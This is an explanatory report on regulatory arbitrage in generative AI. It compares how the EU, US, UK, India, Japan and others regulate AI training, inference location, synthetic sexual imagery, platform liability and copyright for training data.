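# Regulatory arbitrage in where generative AI models are trained, hosted and served

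## Where a generative model is trained, hosted and served, and whose law applies

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Countries' laws differ on which outputs are illegal, who is legally responsible for them, and which steps in building a model need permission. A developer can carry out those steps in different countries, so it can sometimes choose whose rules apply to each. Regulatory arbitrage means placing an activity under a more lenient law while keeping its benefits, such as access to users elsewhere.

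A hypothetical company with its office in Singapore runs an image generator. It trained the model in a rented data centre in Malaysia and keeps the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) with a file host in the United States. Servers in Japan answer the requests, and most of the paying subscribers live in France. Each of these five countries has some claim over the business, but none has all of it on its territory.

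Companies already divide their work in similar ways. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their latest language models in south-east Asian data centres. The news site TechSpot adds that Chinese companies increasingly run the finished models on domestic chips. Companies also use finished models from other countries. Fortune (2026) reports that the American startup Cursor used Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to help build its own coding agent.

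### The stages, and how easily each one moves

Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights. It needs thousands of connected specialised chips, a large and steady power supply, training data, engineers to keep the run going, and a legal entity to sign the lease. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of computing capacity as national power, describes training as work done in dedicated facilities with specialised hardware. Few countries have such facilities. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) draws on a census of public cloud chips that divides countries into a "Compute North" able to develop models, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run them, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

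Choosing a training site is much easier than changing it later. Training, unlike running an application, does not require frequent exchange of data with users, as *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) points out, so a new cluster can be far from any customer. Once the chips are installed, moving them means a new lease, another installation and weeks in which expensive hardware and staff sit idle. The delay would be longer for a developer that had nowhere else to go. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

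Weights are the easiest part to move. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, The Next Web reported, and was the largest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) at its launch. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which can be transferred in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second, or in under forty minutes at ten. Storing them requires no special chips and hardly any staff.

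Inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request, is easier to move between countries than training but harder than hosting. Moonshot recommends at least 64 of Nvidia's H20 chips for running Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware, so one working copy fits in a small part of a data centre almost anywhere. An operator with servers in several countries can send each request to whichever country has spare capacity. Large volumes of requests are harder to move. Moonshot ran out of capacity to serve K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list, while other companies began serving the same weights.

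A company's seat consists of its registration, bank accounts, contracts and people. A lawyer can set up a foreign company in days, but founders and engineers take longer to move, and staff who stay behind remain within reach of the old country's courts.

### The grounds on which a state claims authority

International law gives states several footholds, and the invented image generator touches all of them.

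- Where the act happened. Malaysia can regulate the training run, and Japan the servers, because both are on its soil.
- Who did it. Singapore can regulate a company registered there, and many states also prosecute some crimes that their own nationals commit abroad.
- Where the harm fell. If the service makes a fake nude of a woman in Canada, Canada may claim authority over the people responsible although the company has never done business there.
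- Whether the company offers the product in the state's market. France and the European Union can set conditions on selling to French subscribers, wherever the seller sits.

The location of an act on a network is often arguable. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) describe a suit against Google under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Google argued that the law did not apply because its conduct took place on remote cloud servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, citing the fact that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them through an Illinois internet address. The ruling decided only whether the suit could go ahead, and it came from within one country's courts, but it shows that a judge can set server location aside.

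A regulator can fine a foreign company but may be unable to enforce the fine if the company has no money, staff or office in the regulator's jurisdiction. Yew and colleagues quote testimony from 1998, when Europe was bringing in its privacy directive, in which Robert Litan doubted that any agency could discipline operators who moved their servers offshore. The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring certain foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU.

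### Article 2 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies above all on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as it stands after the changes of July 2026. Under Article 2(1) the Act applies, among others, to:

- providers (roughly, those who develop a system or model and release it under their own name) that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the Union market, wherever the provider is established;
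- deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are established or located in the Union;
- providers and deployers in other countries, "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

"Placing on the market" means first making a system or model available in the Union, which covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The French subscriptions are therefore enough to bring the image generator under the Act, even if none of its machines are in Europe.

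Suppose the company refuses French customers, and a French advertising agency hires a studio in Tokyo to run the generator and email the pictures back. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes this sort of arrangement, in which a Union operator contracts work out to a foreign one that processes the data abroad and returns only the results, and it gives preventing circumvention as a reason for the output rule. The recital is narrower than the Article, though, because it refers to output "intended to be used" in the Union rather than output that "is used" there. If the studio makes a poster for a Japanese client and a French magazine reprints it, the Article's wording suggests that the rule applies, while the recital's suggests that it does not. Recitals guide courts in reading a law but do not override its articles.

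The output rule also applies only to AI systems, while the market rule covers general-purpose models as well. On that wording, the output rule does not cover a developer who supplies only model weights outside the Union and never places them on its market, but it does cover a company that builds a service on those weights and sends the results to the Union.

Yew and colleagues look for ways around these rules. In the most plausible one, a foreign employee reads the system's output, makes a decision, and sends only the decision to Europe. The company can then argue that nobody in the Union used the output of an AI system. They concede that Recital 22 anticipates part of this, and that the Act is too new for much evidence of companies trying it. They also suggest that deployers might place servers outside the Union, but this looks weaker because the rule for deployers depends on where the organisation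 is. A bank in Paris that rents computers in Ohio is still covered.

Training is nearly absent from the list. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which added a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes the same approach. Under its recitals, the ban stops providers from releasing such systems but not from developing the technical capability. Some duties on a finished model do depend on its training. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, as *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes, but that count is the same wherever the training takes place. Moving a training run out of Europe therefore avoids few obligations under the Act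 itself, with copyright the main open question.

### Arbitrage and its alternatives

A company that faces a strict rule has several courses open to it, and people often call all of them arbitrage.

- It can comply everywhere, building one product to the strictest standard.
- It can block by country, refusing a service or function to users who appear to be in the strict state and offering it elsewhere. Those users are the price.
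- It can leave the market, closing its accounts, sales and support there.
- It can hide, concealing who runs the service or from where. The law still applies, and the operator is betting that nobody will find them.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules spread abroad, divides a company's lawful options into two decisions. The company first decides whether to stay in the EU market, and it is more likely to stay if that market is larger. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one compliant product worldwide or a separate version for the EU.

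Arbitrage is a further option, in which the company keeps its users and product but openly changes which law governs some part of the work. This works only if the strict rule attaches to something the company can move. A company can escape a rule on where servers are located by moving them. A rule on selling to French users applies wherever the servers are, so a company that wants to escape it usually ends up blocking, leaving or hiding. Yew and colleagues use a related word, "avoision", for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Avoision is broader than arbitrage because it includes relabelling a product without moving anything.

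### When moving pays

A simple rule covers most of the decision. A company gains by moving an activity if

saving in compliance cost + saving in expected liability > cost of moving + lost revenue

Expected liability is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, and the saving from moving abroad is the difference between expected liability at home and abroad. The figures here are invented and cover one year, with amounts in millions of euros. A successful claim over the training data would cost 60, with a 5% chance if the model is trained at home and 1% if it is trained abroad. A penalty for illegal output would cost 50, with a 4% chance if the server is at home and 1% if it is abroad.

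| | Training run already under way | Server, rule attaches to its location | Server, rule attaches to users' market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected liability saved | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cost of moving | 14.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lost revenue | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Result | 6.4 < 19.0: stay | 2.1 > 0.6: move | 0 < 0.6: stay |

Whether the same server moves abroad depends on what the rule applies to. The training run stays because moving it now is expensive. If the developer had not yet rented anything, going abroad might cost only 2 million in higher rent and travel, with no delay, well below the 6.4 million it would gain by moving.

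For large companies, the likelihood of being fined under the AI Act seems to matter more than the cost of compliance. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000 for some systems, and compare this with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Moving servers to another country does not reduce a fine based on global revenue, so the company saves only if the move makes the regulator less likely to impose or collect the fine.

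The rule works badly where a law forbids something outright. Export controls can keep a developer from getting the chips it needs at home at any price, and if it stays there it loses the whole value of the model. That helps explain why Chinese companies made the effort to train abroad.

Companies also cite the possibility of moving when they argue about regulation. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this claim and disputes it. The warning is most convincing for training runs whose location has not been chosen, and much less so where rules like Article 2 apply, since they depend on where the product is sold.

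### Confining inference to a region

Cloud and AI companies sell controls that restrict where inference happens, mainly to customers who must keep data in one place. Ansari calls this "jurisdiction-bounded inference" and finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the four large vendors he examined, all sell some form of it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers three settings for routing requests on Bedrock, its service for running many companies' models. A request can stay in one data-centre region, move among regions within a geography such as the EU, or go to any commercial region in the world. The available settings depend on the model. According to AWS's *Regional availability by models*, a customer in Frankfurt can keep requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 inside the EU, but can use only the worldwide setting for Claude Fable 5.1. For some models the worldwide setting is also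 cheaper per token, the unit of text by which vendors charge.

Under Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers who buy directly from the company have a narrower choice. They can set each request to "us" or "global", and on recent models the "us" setting costs 1.1 times the standard price. There is no European setting, so customers who need one have to use a cloud platform. According to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, regional endpoints on these platforms keep storage and processing in the chosen area. The French company Mistral also has regional endpoints, but each serves only the models hosted in that region, according to its *Regional inference*.

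These guarantees are limited. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists ten regions where eligible organisations can store their content, but they can also confine inference to the region in only three of them: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Even in those three, the guarantee covers only processing on GPUs, so routing, logins and the extraction of text from uploaded files may still happen elsewhere. Anthropic's US setting has a similar limit. Anthropic warns that connected services such as Slack or Google Drive process data on their own machines, which may be outside the United States.

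The controls restrict where the computation runs but not who may receive the result. Under Article 2, a server confined to Tokyo that sends pictures to Lyon is in the same position as a server in Lyon. The controls also depend on an honest vendor. Ansari rates the technique as deployable today but finds none of his twenty mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the servers itself. Networks that split one request among volunteers' machines in several countries weaken the controls further, because each machine holds only a fragment of the work. Someone who has downloaded open weights onto their own computer has no vendor to set the region.

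## How countries define illegal synthetic images and who is held liable

National laws on synthetic sexual images differ on whether a crime requires a real victim, and on whether making, keeping or sharing the image is enough to commit it. The first difference matters for a photorealistic sexual image of a child who does not exist, which is a wholly synthetic form of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The second matters for a fake nude of a real woman that a user has a chatbot make in a private conversation and never shows to anyone. The fake nude is a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but in many countries the offence begins only when somebody shares the picture.

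### The child who does not exist

American law on wholly synthetic images of child sexual abuse starts from the constitution's protection of speech. In 1996 Congress extended the ban on child pornography to any sexually explicit picture that "is, or appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002). In earlier cases it had let states ban child pornography, even in the home, because abusers harm real children to make it and the pictures record the abuse. It reasoned that images made without any child lack that link. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to seduce children, that the images whet the appetites of paedophiles, that a ban would shrink the market for real abuse images, and that prosecutors could not tell virtual images from real ones. The Court rejected each argument, but it did not protect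 obscene images or rule on "morphed" pictures, which alter photographs of real children.

In 2003 Congress used the obscenity exception to pass 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which makes it an offence to knowingly make, share or receive a sexual image of a minor, or to hold one in order to share it. A separate subsection makes simple possession a crime. The law covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings and sculptures (OpenJurist, *18 USC 1466A*). The child need not exist, but under the main definition the image must be obscene. Roughly, a jury has to find that it appeals to prurient interest by local community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A photorealistic image of child abuse would usually meet that test. Another federal law defines child pornography to include computer images "indistinguishable"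 from a real minor, but a defendant can generally defend against that charge by proving that the image was made without using an actual child.

The main test of § 1466A against generative AI is the prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. According to the government's account in the Seventh Circuit's opinion, printed in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Anderegg and alleged that he had made hundreds of images on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a child under sixteen. They conceded that the images showed no actual child.

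The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. On 25 August 2026 the appeal court upheld the dismissal, relying on Stanley v. Georgia (1969), which held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The government argued that Stanley did not apply because the laptop and the software had crossed state lines, and because that case concerned films of adults. The judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the ruling depended on the privacy of the home rather than on what the films showed. The Supreme Court had already rejected the government's remaining arguments in 2002. The appeal court also reviewed research on whether viewing such material leads to abuse and found it inconclusive. Two of the three judges added that the lower courts would benefit from new Supreme Court guidance, now that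 AI images are so hard to tell from photographs.

The ruling binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and it concerns only possession at home. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images stand. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, left in place a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children, and held that the constitution does not protect obscene images whether the child is real or fictional, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The two decisions are compatible because receiving an image is a different act from possessing it. Neither decision protects online generators, because they make images and send them across a network, and § 1466A still covers those acts if the operator acts knowingly. Whether an operator "knowingly" produces an image that one of its million users requested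 is harder to determine, and the Anderegg case does not settle it because it concerned a man who made the images himself.

In the EU, Directive 2011/93 sets minimum rules for member states. Its definition of child pornography includes "realistic images of a child" in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes, so it can cover synthetic images. States must make it a crime to produce, distribute, offer, possess or knowingly gain access to such material. The maximum sentence must be at least one year for possession, two for distribution and three for production.

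Under Article 5(8), a member state may decide not to punish a person who made a realistic image and keeps it solely for private use, as long as no material showing real children went into making it and there is no risk that it will spread. This resembles the American position on home possession, except that the EU exemption can also cover making the image, and national parliaments decide whether to grant it. The drafters did not have generative models in mind. If abuse photographs were in a model's training data, a prosecutor could argue that real material went into every picture the model makes. Some states leave little room for the exemption anyway. Section 184b of Germany's Criminal Code, for example, makes it an offence to possess material that shows an actual or a realistic event.

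The EU is now replacing the directive. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted a position in December 2024 that left out a specific crime for AI-generated material, according to Euronews (2025). Parliament wanted one, and its lead negotiator, Jeroen Lenaers, said that "lifelike AI material will be treated the same as real material", according to the European Parliament's *Fight against child sexual abuse*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 22 June 2026. The new offences include the use of technology to generate such images and AI systems to produce them, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse*. IWF (2026), the British charity that finds and removes abuse images online, adds that the offence covers designing, adapting, distributing and supplying those systems. This would extend criminal liability beyond people who possess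 the images to those who build the tools.

The deal was not yet law in early November 2026, when Parliament's civil liberties committee was due to endorse it, according to EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* reports that member states will have three years to bring their own law into line, so the old differences could last until about the end of 2029. Some will remain after that, because the directive sets only minimum rules and each country still sets its own age of sexual consent. IWF argues that offenders have exploited inconsistencies between member states' laws, which is plausible but is not evidence that anyone moved a service between member states to do so.

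UK law has covered computer-made indecent images of children since the 1990s. The Protection of Children Act 1978, which applies in England and Wales, treats an indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child like a photograph. A pseudo-photograph is an image, however made, that appears to be a photograph, and it is covered if the dominant impression is that the person shown is a child. Making or distributing one is an offence under the 1978 Act, and possessing one is an offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988. English courts have held that knowingly downloading an image to a computer counts as "making" it. The image need only be indecent, not obscene, and there is no exception for private use. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, would also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to produce such images.

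India's definition is also broad. Since 2019, the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act (POCSO) has defined child pornography to include a "computer generated image indistinguishable from an actual child" and images created or altered so that they appear to depict a child. Its possession offence is unusual in requiring that a person who stores the material and fails to delete or report it also intends to share it. In Just Rights for Children Alliance v. S. Harish (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts may infer that intent from the failure to delete or report, which brings the offence close to a ban on possession. Section 67B of the Information Technology Act separately covers creating, downloading and distributing electronic material that depicts children in a sexually explicit manner.

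Japan's 1999 child pornography law covers only images of real children, defined as people under eighteen. In 2014 the legislature made it an offence to possess such material to satisfy one's sexual curiosity, and in 2020 the Supreme Court upheld a conviction over computer graphics modelled on photographs of an actual girl. For images that depict no real child, the authorities have to use Article 175 of the Penal Code, on obscenity, which covers distributing obscene material and keeping it in order to sell it. Australia's federal Criminal Code, by contrast, covers a "representation of a person" who appears to be under eighteen, and makes accessing, sending and possessing such material online a crime.

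Every one of these countries can therefore prosecute someone who sells or distributes the image, although in the United States and Japan the image must be obscene. Their laws differ on whether someone can be prosecuted for making an image alone and keeping it. This difference matters for open-weight models that people run at home, but it helps a company much less, because the company has to send the images to its customers.

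### The fake nude in a private chat

Countries disagree about whether making the adult's picture is a crime. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, criminalises "knowingly publishing" authentic or synthetic intimate images without consent, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*. A fake counts as a "digital forgery" if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture of an identifiable individual. For adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and that the image does not concern a matter of public interest. The user in the hypothetical has published nothing, so they have not committed this crime.

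State law can still apply to that user. IAPP describes the federal rules as adding to a patchwork of deepfake crimes in almost every state, and some states punish creation as well as publication. In Texas, for example, it is an offence to produce or distribute a sexually explicit deepfake of a person without their consent. Generating the same image with the same chatbot can therefore be a crime in Houston but not in a state that punishes only sharing.

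The EU's minimum rule is in Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, which member states must apply by June 2027. Article 5 covers "producing, manipulating or altering and subsequently making accessible to the public" an image that makes it appear that a person is engaged in sexually explicit activities, where this is likely to cause serious harm. Because of the words "and subsequently", the rule does not cover an image that stays in a private chat. The article also covers genuine pictures of "intimate parts", but its clause on fakes mentions only sexual activities, so a fake of a woman standing naked might not be covered even if it is shared. Member states may go further than the directive and close both gaps.

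In England and Wales, the Sexual Offences Act 2003, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, makes it an offence to intentionally create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without consent, unless the creator reasonably believed that the person consented. Asking somebody else to create one is a separate offence. Both offences came into force in February 2026. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person in an intimate state, but nobody has to see it. Sharing such an image, real or fake, had already been a crime since January 2024. So the user in the hypothetical commits an offence in Manchester even if the chatbot's servers are in Oregon.

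Indian law has no offence that plainly covers a sexual deepfake that a user generates in a private chat and does not share. Section 66E of the Information Technology Act, which was written with hidden cameras in mind, covers capturing, publishing or transmitting an image of a person's private area without consent. Sections 67 and 67A cover publishing or transmitting obscene or sexually explicit material. A prosecutor could argue that the service transmitted the image by sending it to the user. If a court agreed, the company would be the offender and the user might not be. Japan's obscenity and defamation offences also apply only once material leaves the maker's hands, and its 2014 law against revenge pornography dealt with recordings of real people. Australia's 2024 federal offence expressly covers sexual deepfakes, but only when someone transmits them.

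### When the user is not the only one liable

The user who generates an illegal image is the obvious person to blame but is often hard to find, so legislators and claimants look to the model's provider, the host that stores the image, and the platform that shows it to others. One company may do all three jobs. Most countries have safe harbour rules that protect companies from liability for other people's content, often on conditions. Lawmakers wrote these rules for companies that store or pass on what their users bring, whereas a generator makes new content.

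#### Section 230 and the chatbot's answer

Section 230 of the American Communications Act, enacted in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The section protects services from most civil suits and state-law claims, usually even if they knew about the content. It does not affect federal criminal law, so a company prosecuted under § 1466A for knowingly distributing obscene images cannot use it as a defense.

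Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is information provided by "another". A company could argue that its model only transforms material supplied by others, in the user's prompt and the training data, much as a search engine turns web pages into short extracts. Courts have protected services that offered neutral tools which users misused. The opposing argument is that the company's model created the sentence or picture, which makes the company responsible at least "in part". In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a site loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

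That test seems to weigh against the provider in the case of the fake nude, because the user supplies an ordinary photograph and an instruction, while the model generates the naked body, which is the unlawful part. The provider has a better case for immunity when a chatbot closely repeats a claim that the user typed. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 argument in Gonzalez v. Google that AI-generated content may fall outside Section 230, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the section, have said they did not intend it to cover such content, though neither view binds a court. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot, a Florida federal court let most of the claims proceed in 2025. It did not decide whether Section 230 applied, because the company had not relied on it at that stage.

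Anyone sued in an American court can use Section 230 as a defence, including foreign companies. Being based in the United States brings a different advantage, because under the SPEECH Act of 2010 American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment against an online service if Section 230 would have barred the claim. A woman who wins damages in London for a defamatory fake image may therefore be unable to collect them from a platform whose assets are all in California. If the platform's own model made the image, the outcome also depends on the unsettled question of whether Section 230 covers chatbot output.

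#### Removal within 48 hours

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, whether or not the platform made them. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms must give people a way to report such images, and must remove each image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency that enforces the rule. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The law covers websites, apps, social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and games, mainly services that exist to carry what their users post. Inside Privacy's *The Take It Down Act's notice and removal requirements enter into effect* reports that the FTC has already sent warning letters and opened a website for complaints.

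A foreign platform with American users has reason to comply with the rule, because the FTC's powers extend to foreign conduct that causes reasonably foreseeable injury in the United States. The rule is a poor fit for a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it, since such a chatbot is not obviously a forum for users' content. The woman in the picture also could not ask for its removal unless she knew it existed.

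#### Knowledge in the European Union

Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), a host is not liable for information it stores at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge of illegal content and acts "expeditiously" to remove or disable access to it once it does. A sufficiently precise notice from a member of the public can give the host that knowledge. The Act sets no general deadline in hours, and Article 8 prevents governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users store.

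Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act can exempt a host from liability for content it stores for users. A gallery where users post generated pictures is a host for those pictures, but the exemption fits badly for the service that generated them, because it did not receive them from a user. The word "another" in Section 230 raises the same problem. Losing the exemption does not by itself make a company liable, because liability comes from some other rule, usually a national one. The Act also defines illegal content by reference to EU and national law, so a host serving Germany and Italy may have to treat the same picture differently in each country. The Act applies to services offered to people in the Union, wherever the provider is established, and a non-EU provider must name a legal representative there.

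The hosting exemption has given hosts less protection since December 2025, when the EU's Court of Justice decided Russmedia (case C-492/23). An anonymous advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site had used a woman's photographs and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but copies had spread elsewhere. The court held that the site shared responsibility under data protection law, should have checked such sensitive advertisements before publishing them, and could not rely on the hosting exemption to avoid those duties. The case did not concern an AI image, and the exemption at issue was an older version of Article 6. However, a fake nude of an identifiable woman raises much the same issue, so a host that waits for complaints now takes a larger risk.

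#### Prevention in the United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services where users can encounter each other's content to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know of it. The most serious kinds include child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

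The duties in the UK's Online Safety Act apply to a foreign service if it has a significant number of British users, targets the British market, or is accessible there and presents a material risk of significant harm. They cover AI-generated pictures that users post just as they cover photographs. A chatbot that answers one person at a time and does not search the web can fall outside the Act, even though the user who asks it for a fake nude commits a crime.

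#### India's rules on synthetic content

India has gone furthest in placing duties on the generating tool. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects intermediaries from liability for other people's information if they follow the government's due-diligence rules. An amendment to those rules, in force since 20 February 2026, defines "synthetically generated information" broadly as audio or visual content made or altered by computer so that it appears real and is likely to pass for a natural person or a real event. The definition excludes routine good-faith editing.

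A service that lets people create synthetic content must use reasonable technical measures to stop them from making illegal material, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. It must label lawful synthetic content prominently and, where technically feasible, embed lasting metadata or a similar marker of its origin. Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. The amendment also cut the time a platform has to act on a court or government order from thirty-six hours to three, and on a complaint about intimate images, including artificially morphed ones, from twenty-four hours to two.

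A company that ignores the rules loses its safe harbour. That is a strong threat to a social network, which could then face claims over anything its users post. The threat is weaker for a company that only runs a generator, which may never have had safe harbour for its own model's output. Japan is much less demanding. Under a law in force since April 2025, the largest platforms there generally have seven days to decide on a removal request and notify the requester.

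### Where the differences could influence an operator

Few of these rules depend on where a server is. The table lists the incentives that remain for a commercial operator at each stage and the reasons they are often weaker than they appear.

| Stage | How the laws differ | Incentive | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and releasing an image tool | The EU's new ban on undressing systems and its planned criminal offence target those who supply the tool. US federal law has no equivalent offence aimed at the tool. | Develop in the United States and release there first | Releasing the tool in the EU brings the ban with it. Supplying one knowingly for abuse images risks prosecution in the US as well. |
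| Generating synthetic CSAM for customers | The gaps in the US, some EU states and Japan concern people who keep images privately. | Almost none | The operator makes and sends the images, and all the countries compared here can prosecute distribution. |
| Generating images of real adults | Making a fake nude is a crime in England and Wales. US federal, EU and Japanese rules start at sharing. | Keep servers and staff out of England | The English user still commits an offence, and the victim can complain wherever the servers are. |
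| Hosting what users post | The deadline for intimate images is two hours in India and 48 hours in the US. The EU has no fixed number of hours, and Japan's largest platforms have seven days. | Host where staff can work to the slowest deadline | Deadlines depend mostly on where the service has users. |
| Seat and assets | US courts refuse to enforce some foreign defamation judgments. India requires large social media platforms to have a compliance officer living there, whom it can prosecute. | Keep money in the US and stay too small for the Indian rule | The American rule does not stop US federal prosecutors or the FTC, and a company that wants a large Indian audience cannot stay small there. |

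## Training abroad and copyright: Getty Images v Stability AI and the EU's response

Whether copying a work infringes copyright depends on the law of the country where the copy is made. A French photographer whose pictures appear in a training set has separate rights in France, Britain, Japan and other members of the Berne Convention, which protect each other's authors. Each right covers only acts in its own country. If a developer copied her pictures in a Malaysian data centre, Malaysian law decides whether it needed her permission, even if the developer's office is in Singapore and its customers are in France.

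Training involves a lot of copying. Developers download the works, store them, convert them into a form the model can process, and load them into the chips' memory in batches, often many times over. These steps can happen in different countries. LAION-5B, a dataset compiled by a German non-profit and used to train Stable Diffusion, contains web addresses and captions but not the images, so anyone who trains on it has to download the images first. A developer that wants all its copying to fall under one country's law therefore has to keep track of where its engineers store images as well as where its chips are, since saving training images to a laptop in London makes a copy in the United Kingdom.

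### Which countries allow copying for training

A&O Shearman's *Training and deploying AI models around the world* notes that where copying takes place affects which defences a developer can use. The main defences are text and data mining exceptions, which allow copying for computer analysis without permission, and American fair use.

| Law | Commercial training without a licence | Can the owner refuse? | Main limit |
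|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Copyright Act, Article 30-4 | Yes | No | No unreasonable harm to the owner's interests |
| Singapore, Copyright Act 2021, section 244 | Yes | No | Lawful access to the work |
| United States, fair use | Depends on the case | No formal opt-out | Courts weigh four factors afterwards |
| EU, Directive 2019/790, Article 4 | Yes | Yes | Lawful access, and no opt-out by the owner |
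| UK, Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, section 29A | No | Not for non-commercial research | Non-commercial research only |

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in its present form since 2019, permits any necessary use of a work whose purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it, or to let others enjoy them. It lists data analysis as an example, which would include extracting statistical patterns from novels. Guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 describes some limits. Training a model to reproduce the expression in particular works has enjoyment as one of its purposes, and copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis could unreasonably harm the owner.

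Singapore is stricter about where the works come from. A developer there needs lawful access, so it cannot bypass a paywall, and it cannot knowingly copy from a flagrantly infringing site. It can share its copies only to verify results or for collaborative research. However, the Act voids any contract term that would remove the exception, so a website's terms of use cannot forbid the analysis.

American law gives a developer less certainty. To decide whether copying is fair use, courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. Anthropic, the defendant in one of those cases, still agreed to pay about $1.5 billion because it had built a library from pirated copies. A federal appeals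 court has since upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had copied editorial summaries from a legal database to build a competing research tool, a product quite different from a general chatbot (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The dispute between OpenAI and a group of newspapers and authors was still open in November 2026, when the music industry intervened because its own lawsuits depend on the same question (Cooke, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI’s big legal battle with newspapers*, 2026).

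EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining. The first lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. The second lets anyone, including commercial developers, mine works they have lawful access to unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. For online material the reservation should be machine-readable, such as a crawler instruction in a site's robots.txt file. German courts have disagreed over whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms is enough.

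The UK's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs licences. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out system like the EU's. Its consultation received 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*), and the most popular option was to strengthen copyright, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 18 March, proposed no change for now. Ministers are still considering a narrower exception for science and research, according to the law firm Wiggin.

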